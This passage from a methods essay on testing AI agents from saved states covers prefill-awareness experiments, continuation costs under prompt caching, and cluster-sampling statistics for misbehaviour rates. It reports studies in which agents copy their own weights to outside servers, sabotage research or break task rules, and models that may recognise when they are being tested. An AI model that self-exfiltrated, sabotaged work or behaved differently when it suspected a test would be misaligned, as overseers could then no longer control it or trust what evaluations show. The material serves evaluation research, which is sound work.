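*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* starts from failures that arose naturally, while *Lost in Recovery* (2026) deliberately creates them for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. It replays a successful sequence of actions several times and keeps it only if it succeeds every time. It then pushes the sequence off course and tests whether the agent can get back. Because the tester knows that recovery is possible, a failure can't be blamed on an impossible task. However,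 the filter leaves out tasks with unpredictable environments, where recovery may be hardest.

### Continuing a history the model did not write

A prefill is text that a tester inserts into a history as if the model had written it, so the tester doesn't have to run the agent up to that point. Macar and colleagues' results suggest that models may treat text they did not write differently from their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can recognise such text.

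Their most safety-relevant test used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights to an outside server or sabotaging research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and another model checked whether they looked realistic. Wang and colleagues cut each transcript shortly before one of its later misaligned messages, presented the rest to a model as its own past, and generated one continuation. They then counted how often the model stopped misbehaving, and how often it also acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong:

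| Model | Did not continue the misbehaviour | Acknowledged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | about 94% | not among the highest |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 92% | about 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 76% | about 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | about 58% | not among the highest |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of acknowledgement, about 48%, and most models were below 10%. Newer models did better at stopping, but that alone does not show that they are better aligned. Wang and colleagues note that the improvement could also come from newer models being better at recognising that the actions are wrong, that the history isn't their own, or that the situation is a test.

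Wang and colleagues therefore asked each model afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. This figure has no control, because they had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly. The model might deny writing any transcript that shows serious misconduct, including its own.

A second experiment included the control but tested trivial preferences. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When they asked Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted text, it said so in 9% to 35% of the cases where someone had, depending on where the text was, and never said so when the text was genuine.

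Opus 4.5 also went back to its usual answer in about half of the cases where text was inserted into its reasoning, often without identifying the text as foreign. Across all the models, detecting inserted text and resisting it were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning in 87% of cases, but its ability to detect the insertion fell to about chance. When it objected openly, it either blamed the question or treated the text as its own mistake, writing in one answer, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

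These results weaken the most worrying explanation of the 500-transcript test, which is that Opus 4.5 stopped so often because it recognized the test. The model can reject bad content without noticing that someone planted it. But that explanation remains possible for transcripts of serious misconduct, which were much longer and contained many more clues.

Models rarely mention such suspicions unprompted. When Wang and colleagues simply asked 14 models to continue conversations with replaced messages, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 said that the messages weren't theirs. A tester who searches the transcripts for complaints will therefore miss most cases in which the model could have recognized that messages had been replaced.

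Imitating the model's style makes an inserted history harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the inserted text five examples of the target's own answers, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. A saved state from the model's own run needs no imitation because the model did write the history, as long as the harness restores the messages exactly.

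### Comparing two models from one saved state

A company considering a new model might run both the old and new models from a state saved during the old model's run. Both then face the same full disk and the same instructions. But the old model wrote the history, so the new one is in the same position as Wang and colleagues' subjects. If the new model behaves differently, the cause could be its own tendencies or its reaction to another model's work.

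Wang and colleagues tested how well models can tell their own histories from others' in realistic material. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model recognised its own work and how often it recognised someone else's, so guessing gives 50%. With one wording of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on long coding runs and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74% respectively. Scores changed a great deal with other wordings, and most models scored close to 50% when the question did not mention that someone might have inserted text.

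The models also relied on misleading clues. Some, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. When shown a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro said it remembered the whole thought process. A new model might therefore treat a smooth history as its own work and a troubled one as someone else's.

The testing software, Inspect, also added a clue. When it saved messages from GPT-5.2 and later reloaded them for another model, it inserted hidden tags with encoded message numbers. Inspect's viewer didn't show the tags, but the new model received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags shifted its attributions of authorship by 24 percentage points on chats, about 8 points in the opposite direction on coding runs (with only 47 transcripts per condition),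 and under 3 points on a third set of transcripts. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the raw requests that the harness sends, which is useful for anyone who restores a saved conversation.

Souly and colleagues ran into the same problem when they loaded finished transcripts into models' contexts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. This is a fork, and its advantage is that the question can't influence a run that is already over. But all their examples of real use came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the other models were judging real-use transcripts that another model had written.

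When a fork switches to another provider's model, the new model also can't read the old one's encrypted reasoning, so it gets the old model's actions without the reasoning behind them.

A tester can estimate how much the author of the history matters by saving states from both models' runs and starting both models from each. These figures are invented for the billing example:

| | Histories written by model A | Histories written by model B |
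| --- | --- | --- |
| A deletes the records | 30% | 22% |
| B deletes the records | 12% | 20% |

If the tester used only A's histories, B would seem to delete records less than half as often as A (12% against 30%). On B's histories, the two models hardly differ. When each model continues its own history, as it would in normal use, the rates are 30% for A and 20% for B. These rates also reflect any difference in how the models got into the situation, which users would experience but which is separate from how the models respond to the same state.

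Swapping the model at a fork is a faithful test when people will switch an agent to a newer model in the middle of a long job, because the new model will then inherit another model's history. For other comparisons, it is safer to use one model's saved states as a source of situations and check the result on the second model's own runs. Starting both models from the same states also allows a paired analysis, which can detect smaller differences with the same number of continuations.

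### Forking in published safety assessments

According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI made it a major part of its tests for research sabotage. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has rollback on by default, but the option to write the start of the target's answer is off because many leading models no longer accept this.

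Developers have also reported continuation tests in system cards, their safety reports on new models. Wang and colleagues describe one from the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in which Anthropic found that once Opus 4 believed it had begun to copy itself to an outside server, it generally continued. Anthropic interpreted this as excessive deference to a user who was, in effect, a past instance of the model. Wang and colleagues also cite the 2026 cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among assessments that insert or edit earlier model output.

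Petri and the continuation tests fork messages without a real sandbox. OpenAI replayed its internal incidents in environments that it could rebuild only imperfectly. Checking each rebuilt step against the recording, as Shen and colleagues do, would at least have shown which of those environments had diverged from the originals.

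## How much does forking save?

An experiment with hundreds of continuations, like that of Shen and colleagues, is affordable only if a continuation costs far less than a run from the start. Call the cost of reaching the state P, the cost of one continuation B, and the cost of saving and restoring the state S. Then N tests cost

```
from the start:       N × (P + B)
from a saved state:   P + S + N × B
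```

In the billing example, P is $40 and B is $2, so 100 fresh runs cost $4,200. A hundred continuations cost $40 + $200 = $240, plus S. Leaving S aside, the tester's $1,000 pays for 23 fresh runs or 480 continuations. The ratio between the two costs grows with the number of tests:

| Tests | Fresh runs | Continuations (without S) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $42 | $42 | 1 |
| 5 | $210 | $50 | 4.2 |
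| 20 | $840 | $80 | 10.5 |
| 100 | $4,200 | $240 | 17.5 |
| 500 | $21,000 | $1,040 | 20.2 |

The ratio cannot exceed (P + B)/B, which is 21 here, because every continuation still costs $2. It reaches half that limit when N = P/B, or 20 continuations.

Subtracting the second cost from the first gives the amount saved, (N − 1) × P − S. B cancels out, so forking saves money whenever S is less than (N − 1) × P. With two tests, forking saves the billing tester money if saving and restoring cost less than $40.

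Using several saved states costs more. If the tester takes ten states from ten separate runs and starts ten continuations from each, the total is $600 and the ratio falls to 7. Forking saves more when the state is rare. If the disk fills up in only one fresh run in twenty, and the other nineteen also cost $40 each, reaching that state once costs $800 on average. Observing it 100 times costs about $80,200 with fresh runs and about $1,000 with forks from one saved state.

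Forking may save little time on the first experiment, because a tester with enough machines can start all 100 fresh runs at once. It saves more time on the next one. If the tester changes a tool result, new continuations take minutes, while fresh runs take hours.

### What one continuation costs

The invented $40 and $2 are plausible at current prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at the High effort setting and $44.70 at Max on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project.

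Because the harness sends the whole context again at every turn, ten turns from a prefix of 200,000 tokens involve at least 2 million input tokens. Providers charge much less for the part that is still in the key-value cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives these prices per million tokens for Fable 5.2:

- $8 for input without caching
- $10 for writing input to the cache for five minutes, or $16 for one hour
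- $0.20 for reading input from the cache
- $40 for output

Suppose that in each turn the agent writes 3,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, and gets back 1,000 tokens of tool results. If the prefix is already in the cache, ten turns cost about $2:

| | Tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **With caching** | | |
| Earlier context, read from the cache | 2,144,000 | $0.43 |
| New context, written to the cache | 36,000 | $0.36 |
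| Output | 30,000 | $1.20 |
| Total | | $1.99 |
| **Without caching** | | |
| Input | 2,180,000 | $17.44 |
| Output | 30,000 | $1.20 |
| Total | | $18.64 |

If the fresh runs used the cache and the continuations did not, the ratio could never exceed $42/$18.64, or about 2.3.

At the same prices, P would be only about $9 for a run that built up 200,000 tokens in fifty such turns, and the ratio could not exceed 5.5. To spend $40, the agent would need more than 200 turns, with compaction along the way. P therefore depends on how much work the agent did before the fork, and the length of the prefix is not a reliable measure of that work. When cache reads are this cheap, the maximum ratio is roughly the number of turns in the whole run divided by the number in the continuation.

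The benefit of caching varies between models. The next table applies the prices in Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, a comparison of providers, to the same ten turns. It assumes every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely.

| Model | Cache read, per million tokens | Ten turns with caching | Ten turns without | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $1.99 | $18.64 | 9.4 |
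| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $2.42 | $18.64 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.20 | $1.17 | $9.32 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | $0.50 | $1.32 | $4.54 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.006 | $0.06 | $0.69 | 11.6 |

With caching, rereading the context makes up about four fifths of the cost on Grok 4.7. It can be a large share on other models too. In October 2026 Anthropic halved the price of cache reads on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) estimates that this made most agentic work about 20% cheaper. If so, cache reads had made up about 40% of the cost of that work.

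Some prices also rise when a prompt exceeds a certain length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles the input and cache prices for the whole request and raises the output price by half. A continuation that starts at 265,000 tokens and adds 4,000 per turn would exceed that length in its third turn. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists no such surcharge for Claude models from version 4.6 on, but the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts above 100,000 tokens.

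### Filling the cache and keeping it

If a tester returns to a saved state the next day, the cache will usually have expired. The first continuation then has to write all 200,000 tokens to the cache again, which on Fable 5.2 costs $2.00 for five minutes of storage or $3.20 for an hour. Each later continuation can read them for $0.04.

This works only if the tester waits for the first continuation's response to begin before launching the other 99. Anthropic's server doesn't store the prefix until then, so if all hundred continuations start at once, each may write its own copy, which would raise the total from about $240 to about $435. OpenAI also offers a request that fills the cache without generating any output, but traffic above 15 requests per minute can be routed to a machine that doesn't have the prefix.

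Anthropic's five-minute cache entries expire five minutes after the start of the last request that wrote or read them, and each use renews them at no charge. If the model takes four minutes to write a response, the next request has to start within about one minute. The billing agent could easily miss that deadline while waiting for a large copying job. Writing the context again would then cost about $2, compared with $0.04 for reading it. In the worst case, the cache expires before every turn and the continuation costs $23.00, more than the $18.64 it would cost without caching. Entries that last an hour prevent most of these expirations and raise the cost of the ten turns only from $1.99 to $2.20. OpenAI's entries last at least 30 minutes by default, and writing one that lasts at least 12 hours costs twice as much.

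Anthropic charges half price for requests submitted in batches, and this discount combines with caching. But an agent needs the results of one turn before it can begin the next, so ten turns take ten batches, and the cache may expire between them. Batches are better suited to tests that need only the agent's next message.

### SPROUT's measured savings

Liu and colleagues measured savings on real coding tasks with SPROUT. Each attempt runs in its own small virtual machine. After every turn, SPROUT saves the disk blocks that changed, along with the matching context. It does not save the machine's memory, because the harness forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends. The billing agent would need changes to work under this rule, because its database server has to keep running between turns.

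SPROUT forks only when the first attempt at a task fails. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier, a program that runs the task's tests, reports which tests failed.
2. The same model that made the attempt reads this report and the transcript, and explains what went wrong.
3. In a second role, the model chooses up to four earlier turns to return to and writes a new first turn for each continuation.
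4. SPROUT restores each state, executes the new turn, and lets the agent continue without further help.
5. If all four continuations fail, SPROUT repeats the process once more with up to three.

The new first turn must read as if the agent had thought of it, and may not mention hidden tests or other branches. Liu and colleagues considered putting the advice in a user message, but found that agents tended to recite it and quote test names from it.

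They compared SPROUT with four independent attempts per task on DeepSWE, counting a task as solved if any attempt passed:

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | SPROUT | SPROUT's tokens, relative to four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 48% |
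| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 52% |

The largest gain came on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.9% of tasks with SPROUT, compared with 66.3% with four attempts. SPROUT also used 61% fewer tokens. However, it had more chances to pass because it could submit up to eight solutions per task.

Most of the gain came from the verifier's feedback. GPT-5.6 Luna's first attempts alone solved 46.0% of the tasks, and four fresh attempts solved 68.1%. When Liu and colleagues restored the chosen states without writing a new first turn, the model solved 49.6%. When it was told only that an attempt had failed, it solved 53.1%. The version without a new first turn ran fewer continuations (183 against 325), so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an agent restarted from the middle of a failed run with no new information usually fails again.

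For this reason, Liu and colleagues say that their experiments measure exploration with feedback, not unaided performance. The 98.2% for Kimi K3 is the share of tasks the search could solve, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary benchmark score. The same applies to tests for misbehaviour. If a reviewer knew that the billing test checks for deleted records, it could return to the turn before the disk filled up and write a first step towards deleting them. As with Petri's rollbacks, this might find a deletion with little compute without showing how common deletions are.

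Token use also depended on how the continuations were divided into rounds. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one round of 32 continuations solved 77.9% of tasks and used 1.85 billion tokens. Eight rounds of one continuation each solved 91.2% and used 0.53 billion, because each new attempt could use information from the previous failure. The eight rounds have to run one after another, whereas the 32 continuations could in principle run at the same time.

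Liu and colleagues also compared SPROUT with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for training Qwen3.8-27B. GRPO makes several attempts at each task and reinforces the better ones. Standard GRPO ran eight attempts from the start, while SPROUT ran two from the start and three continuations of each. This cut the time per training step by 39.5%, from 3.77 hours to 2.28. The cost model predicts a similar saving of 37.5% if the forks occurred halfway through on average, because two full attempts and six half attempts amount to five full attempts instead of eight.

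The model trained with SPROUT also scored 7 to 25 percentage points higher on three benchmarks than the one trained with standard GRPO. Part of that gap exists because standard GRPO lowered the model's scores on two of them, including a drop from 49.4% to 39.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### When the saving shrinks

Forking saves little when the saved state comes early in the run. Reaching the fifth turn costs less than $1 at Fable 5.2's prices, and running ten more turns from there costs about $1.60, so forking reduces the cost per test by a factor of at most about 1.5. A tester would save less than $80 over a hundred tests, which may not justify the work of setting up snapshots.

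Long continuations also reduce the savings. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the billing agent finishes the whole migration after the disk fills up, which takes another $40 of work. A hundred continuations then cost $4,040 and a hundred fresh runs cost $8,000, so forking saves only about half. The tester can often reduce B by stopping each continuation once the agent has deleted the records or asked for permission.

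S is large when the sandbox has a lot of memory to save. Dong and colleagues cite about 4 seconds per GiB for E2B's snapshots. At that rate, a machine with 64 GiB would pause for over four minutes, most of a five-minute cache lifetime. Frequent saving also adds up. In their tests of agents that constantly returned to earlier states, saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time on existing systems.

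Storage grows with every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues gave each DeepSWE machine 8 GB of memory, and Kimi K3 took about 115 steps per task, so saving the full memory after every step would need up to about 920 GB per attempt before compression. SPROUT avoids this by storing only changed disk blocks. A tester who needs the memory can save it less often.

Each continuation also needs its own sandbox. OpenAI charges for hosted containers by the 20-minute session, at $0.12 for 4 GB of memory and $1.92 for 64 GB. The smaller container adds 6% to the $2 cost of a continuation, and the larger one nearly doubles it, even if the ten turns take only a minute. A fresh run also needs the container for the hours before the fork, so renting a larger one raises P as well as B.

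## How much evidence do many continuations from one state give?

The billing tester's $1,000 pays for 23 fresh runs or 480 continuations from one saved state. Because the continuations share the same history up to that state, how much evidence they give depends on how much the agent's behaviour varies between saved states.

### The rate from one state and the rate over all runs

Suppose the agent deletes the old records in 144 of the 480 continuations, or 30%. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 480), about 2.1 percentage points, so the deletion rate from this state probably lies between 26% and 34%.

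That interval covers only this state. The agent may have noted early in this run that the records looked obsolete. In another run, it might have copied the ban on deleting them into its plan and then deleted them in only 5% of continuations. Let p_j be the deletion rate from saved state j, and μ the average of p_j over all the states in which runs encounter a full disk. The deletion rate over all runs is μ times the chance that the disk fills up. For simplicity, assume that the tester has made the disk small enough to fill up in every run, so that the rate over all runs is μ.

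Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same distinction for ordinary question-and-answer tests. He treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set, and separates a model's average score on one question from its average over the whole set. Asking one question a thousand times gives a precise estimate of the model's average on that question but very little information about the others.

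### Where the uncertainty comes from

Survey statisticians often sample in two stages, for example by choosing some hospitals and then some patients in each, so they worked out the mathematics long ago. A tester who takes K saved states from K separate runs and starts n continuations from each is using the same design.

The measured rate for one state differs from μ for two reasons. The state's own rate p_j differs from μ, with variance τ². The n continuations are also like n coin tosses, so the measured rate differs from p_j by chance. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). If σ² is the average of this over the states, the average of n continuations has a chance variance of σ²/n. The two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over K independent states divides the sum by K:

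```
Var(estimate of μ)  =  τ²/K  +  σ²/(K·n)
```

More continuations shrink only the second term. With one saved state, the variance stays above τ² even after a million continuations.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between states:

```
ρ  =  τ² / (τ² + σ²)
```

It runs from 0 to 1. Here are some ways in which the states' rates could average 30%:

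| ρ | How often the agent deletes the records |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% from every state |
| about 0.1 | 15% from half of the states, 45% from the other half |
| about 0.5 | 80% from three states in ten, 9% from the rest |
| 1 | Always from three states in ten, never from the rest |

For comparison, K × n independent fresh runs would have a variance of (τ² + σ²)/(Kn). Dividing the forked design's variance by this gives the design effect, and dividing the number of continuations by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

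```
design effect          =  (nτ² + σ²) / (τ² + σ²)  =  1 + (n − 1)ρ
effective sample size  =  K·n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

Snijders derives the first formula in *Sampling* (2001), for surveys of hospitals and patients. Kalton, Brick and Lê give the second in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, and credit the statistician Leslie Kish with coining the term "design effect" in 1965.

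As n grows, the effective sample size approaches K/ρ but never exceeds it. Medical researchers face the same limit when they recruit patients through a fixed number of clinics. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* describes a study with 14 clinics that needs to estimate a proportion to within 10 percentage points. At ρ = 0.10, it needs 51 patients per clinic. At ρ = 0.15, no number of patients per clinic is enough, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 14/0.15, or about 93. Adding clinics helps much more than adding patients to each clinic. At ρ = 0.10, 20 clinics with 12 patients each are enough, for a total of 240 patients instead of 714.

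The effect can also be large in tests of language models. Miller studied DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. The variance was therefore about nine times as large, so nine questions gave roughly as much evidence as one independent question would have.

### What $1,000 buys

These designs all fit the billing tester's budget, if saving and restoring cost nothing:

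| Design | Outcomes observed | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 fresh runs | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 state × 480 continuations | 480 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 states × 80 | 400 | 45 | 10 |
| 10 states × 30 | 300 | 77 | 19 |
| 15 states × 13 | 195 | 89 | 28 |
| 20 states × 5 | 100 | 71 | 33 |

One state with 480 continuations is the worst design in the table for estimating μ. At ρ = 0.1, its first 100 continuations already have an effective sample size of 9.2, so the remaining 380 cost $760 and add less information than one fresh run. Spending the same total budget on continuations from 15 states gives almost four times as much information as spending it on fresh runs at ρ = 0.1, and slightly more at ρ = 0.5.

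These figures hold only if the states come from separate runs. Ten snapshots from one run share its early turns, so they count as fewer than ten states.

A tester can calculate an error bar without knowing ρ by taking the standard deviation of the K states' deletion rates and dividing it by √K. This includes both sources of variance. With few states, the multiplier for a 95% interval should be larger than the usual 1.96, and for 15 states it is 2.14. The method fails with a single state because one rate has no standard deviation. The 480 continuations contain no information about how much other states differ, so the effective sample sizes of 10 and 2 come entirely from the assumed values of ρ.

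### How large is ρ likely to be?

The closest measurements come from repeated runs of whole tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions 64 times each and calculated ρ, the share of the variation in correctness that came from differences between questions. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and difficulty level. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

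These figures are for runs grouped by question, whereas a forked test groups continuations by saved state. If a tester takes one state from each of many tasks, ρ should be at least as high as it is for runs grouped by task, because two continuations from one state share a history as well as a task. If all the states come from a single task, as in the billing example, ρ could be much lower, because the states differ only in what the agent did before the fork.

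The amount of evidence also depends on how late the tester forks. At the start of a run nothing has happened, so all states are the same and ρ is 0. At the end the outcome is settled, so every state has a rate of 0 or 1 and ρ is 1. For an outcome of the whole run, ρ never falls as the fork moves later. A later fork makes each continuation shorter, but it also makes the continuations more alike.

Much of the difference between runs seems to arise early. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one pair, both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one looked in a file it had guessed and the other searched the whole directory. Only the second run fixed the bug. All continuations forked after that search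 would share its result.

ρ can differ greatly between behaviours in the same states. Cochran's *Variance Formula for an Estimate from Cluster Sample* gives data on 30 Baltimore households from 1947. In eight of the first nine, either everyone had seen a doctor in the past year or nobody had. All nine contained both men and women. Interviewing a second member of each household would therefore add little information about doctor visits, but it would help estimate the share of women. In the billing test, whether the agent deletes the records may depend heavily on the history, while the politeness of its final report may not.

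ρ also differs between models. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, reports that one model scored 0.10 on a task in all three runs, while another reached 0.80 in its best run but could not repeat it. ρ measured on an older model is therefore only a rough guide for its successor.

### How many continuations per state?

The best number balances the cost of reaching a new state against the cost of another continuation. With K states, the total cost is K(P + nB), where P is the cost of reaching a state and B the cost of a continuation. Multiplying this by the variance removes K:

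```
variance × cost  =  (τ² + σ²/n)(P + nB)
                 =  τ²P + σ²B  +  nτ²B  +  σ²P/n
```

Only the last two terms depend on n. One grows with n and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so n²= (P/B)(σ²/τ²). Since σ²/τ² equals (1 − ρ)/ρ,

```
best n  =  √( (P/B) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )
```

In the billing example, P/B is 20, so the best n is 13.4 at ρ = 0.1 and 4.5 at ρ = 0.5. The budget affects only how many states the tester can sample.

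Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, apply this formula, from a textbook by Cochran, to surveys in developing countries. The survey team has to list all the households in an area before interviewing anyone there, much as an agent has to do hours of work before a tester can run the first continuation. Across eight countries, adding an area cost on average 20 times as much as adding an interview, the same ratio as in the billing example. They recommend about 20 women per area, more than the 13 continuations in the billing example, because their average ρ was lower, at 0.06.

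Small errors in n increase the standard error only slightly. Snijders calculates the best design for a study of therapists and their patients, also with a cost ratio of 20. The best number is 11 patients per therapist, but any number from 7 to 18 raises the standard error by less than 4%.

The best n is higher when the state is rare. If the disk fills up in only one run in twenty, reaching that state costs about $800, and at ρ = 0.1 the best n is 60. Each state then costs $920 including its continuations, so the $1,000 budget pays for only one. The tester could still learn a lot about that state but would need a larger budget to estimate μ.

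### Estimating ρ from a pilot

A tester can estimate ρ from a small first round of the same experiment. Suppose the tester saves ten states, runs ten continuations from each, and counts these deletions:

```
0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7
```

The average rate is 30%. The ten rates have a variance of 0.049, but some of this is chance, because ten continuations from one state would not always give the same count. The chance part has to come off first:

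```
σ²  =  average of rate × (1 − rate), times 10/9   =  0.184
τ²  =  0.049 − 0.184/10                           =  0.030
ρ   =  0.030 / (0.030 + 0.184)                    =  0.14
```

Without the subtraction, the estimate would have been 0.21. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula uses the variance of the averages without this subtraction. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, they estimated ρ at 0.43 from two attempts per question and at 0.30 from 64. They attribute the fall to noise in estimates based on few attempts, but the missing subtraction probably explains much of it.

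The pilot's estimate of ρ is imprecise. A formula from Snijders gives a standard error of about 0.10, though the formula is only approximate for yes-or-no outcomes. But choosing n doesn't require a precise estimate. In Aliaga and Ren's table for a cost ratio of 20, the best n is 19 at ρ = 0.05 and 8 at ρ = 0.25, and the pilot's estimate of 0.14 gives 11. The pilot cost $600, and its continuations count towards the final result. The remaining $400 pays for six more states with 11 continuations each.

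### When no continuation goes wrong

If the agent deletes the records in none of the 480 continuations, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no deletions:

```
(1 − p)^480  =  0.05     so     p  =  0.62%
```

For large samples, this bound is close to 3 divided by the number of continuations. The tester can be 95% confident that the deletion rate from this state is below about 0.6%. If a thousand customers' agents reached exactly this state, up to six of them might still delete the records. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 continuations. Forking them costs $6,040, including the run that reaches the state, while 3,000 fresh runs would cost $126,000.

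But the bound covers only the saved state. If the agent always deletes the records in some states and never does in the others, a clean result shows only that the tester picked a harmless state. Even if 95% of states were harmful, the tester would have a 5% chance of picking a harmless one, so at the same confidence level the 480 clean continuations cannot rule out a μ of 95%.

More states narrow this range. Suppose 15 states with 13 continuations each produce no deletions. If every state has the same deletion rate, the 195 continuations are independent and the upper bound on μ is 1.5%. If each state always or never leads to a deletion, the tester has only 15 independent observations and the bound is 18%. The true bound is somewhere between, but the tester can't tell where, because a pilot without deletions gives no estimate of ρ. In the second case, 23 fresh runs without deletions would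 give a better bound, about 12%. A tester whose main worry is a few unusual states with a high failure rate should therefore use more states, and fewer continuations from each, than the formula for the best n suggests.

### Reporting the worst branch

With many continuations, something bad is likely to happen in at least one of them. If the behaviour has probability p in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent attempts is

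```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A behaviour with a 5% chance per attempt appears at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time. That probability is 23% with 5 attempts and 87% with 40, so two models with the same 5% rate would look very different if one got 5 attempts and the other got 40. An auditor can create this difference by rolling back more often for one model, as can happen in Petri.

An "at least once" success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested an agent three times on each of 32 easy tasks in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Across these 96 runs, the agent's average success rate was 40%, but it solved 56% of the tasks at least once and 22% all three times.

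The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same probability, which is often untrue. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of its tasks in a single attempt on average. If each task had that same probability, the agent would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% of them all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Saved states can differ in the same way. If an average rate of 5% comes from one state in twenty where the agent always deletes the records, then 20 continuations from one random state have only a 5% chance of showing the behaviour, while one continuation from each of 20 random states gives a 64% chance.

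Extreme results are also unusual in other ways. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread between the combinations' averages.

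One deletion proves that the agent can delete the records, which is often what a tester wants to know, but presenting that branch as typical is a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against picking the best run after looking at the results. A tester can avoid both problems by fixing the number of states and continuations beforehand and reporting every count, for example "7 deletions in 195 continuations, from 3 of 15 states".

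### Comparing two versions from the same states

The shared past helps answer some questions, such as whether deletions become rarer when the error message about the full disk includes a reminder of the ban. If the tester runs both versions of the message from the same saved states, a state in which the agent is inclined to delete raises both deletion rates, and this effect cancels out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other.

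Here are the standard errors for the difference between the two versions, in percentage points. The calculation assumes that the rate is around 30% and that the reminder changes it equally in every state:

| Design for $1,000 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 fresh runs, split between the versions | 19 | 19 |
| 10 states, 5 for each version, 30 continuations per state | 10 | 21 |
| 10 states, 15 continuations of each version from every state | 5.0 | 3.7 |

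Using the same states halves the standard error at ρ = 0.1 and cuts it by more than four fifths at ρ = 0.5. Snijders gives the design effect for such a comparison as 1 − ρ, so a high correlation makes the comparison more precise, even though it makes estimates of μ less precise. By the formula in Miller's paper, a real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. The paired design at ρ = 0.1 can detect a drop of 14 points, while the fresh runs would need a drop of 54, which is impossible from a starting rate of 30%.

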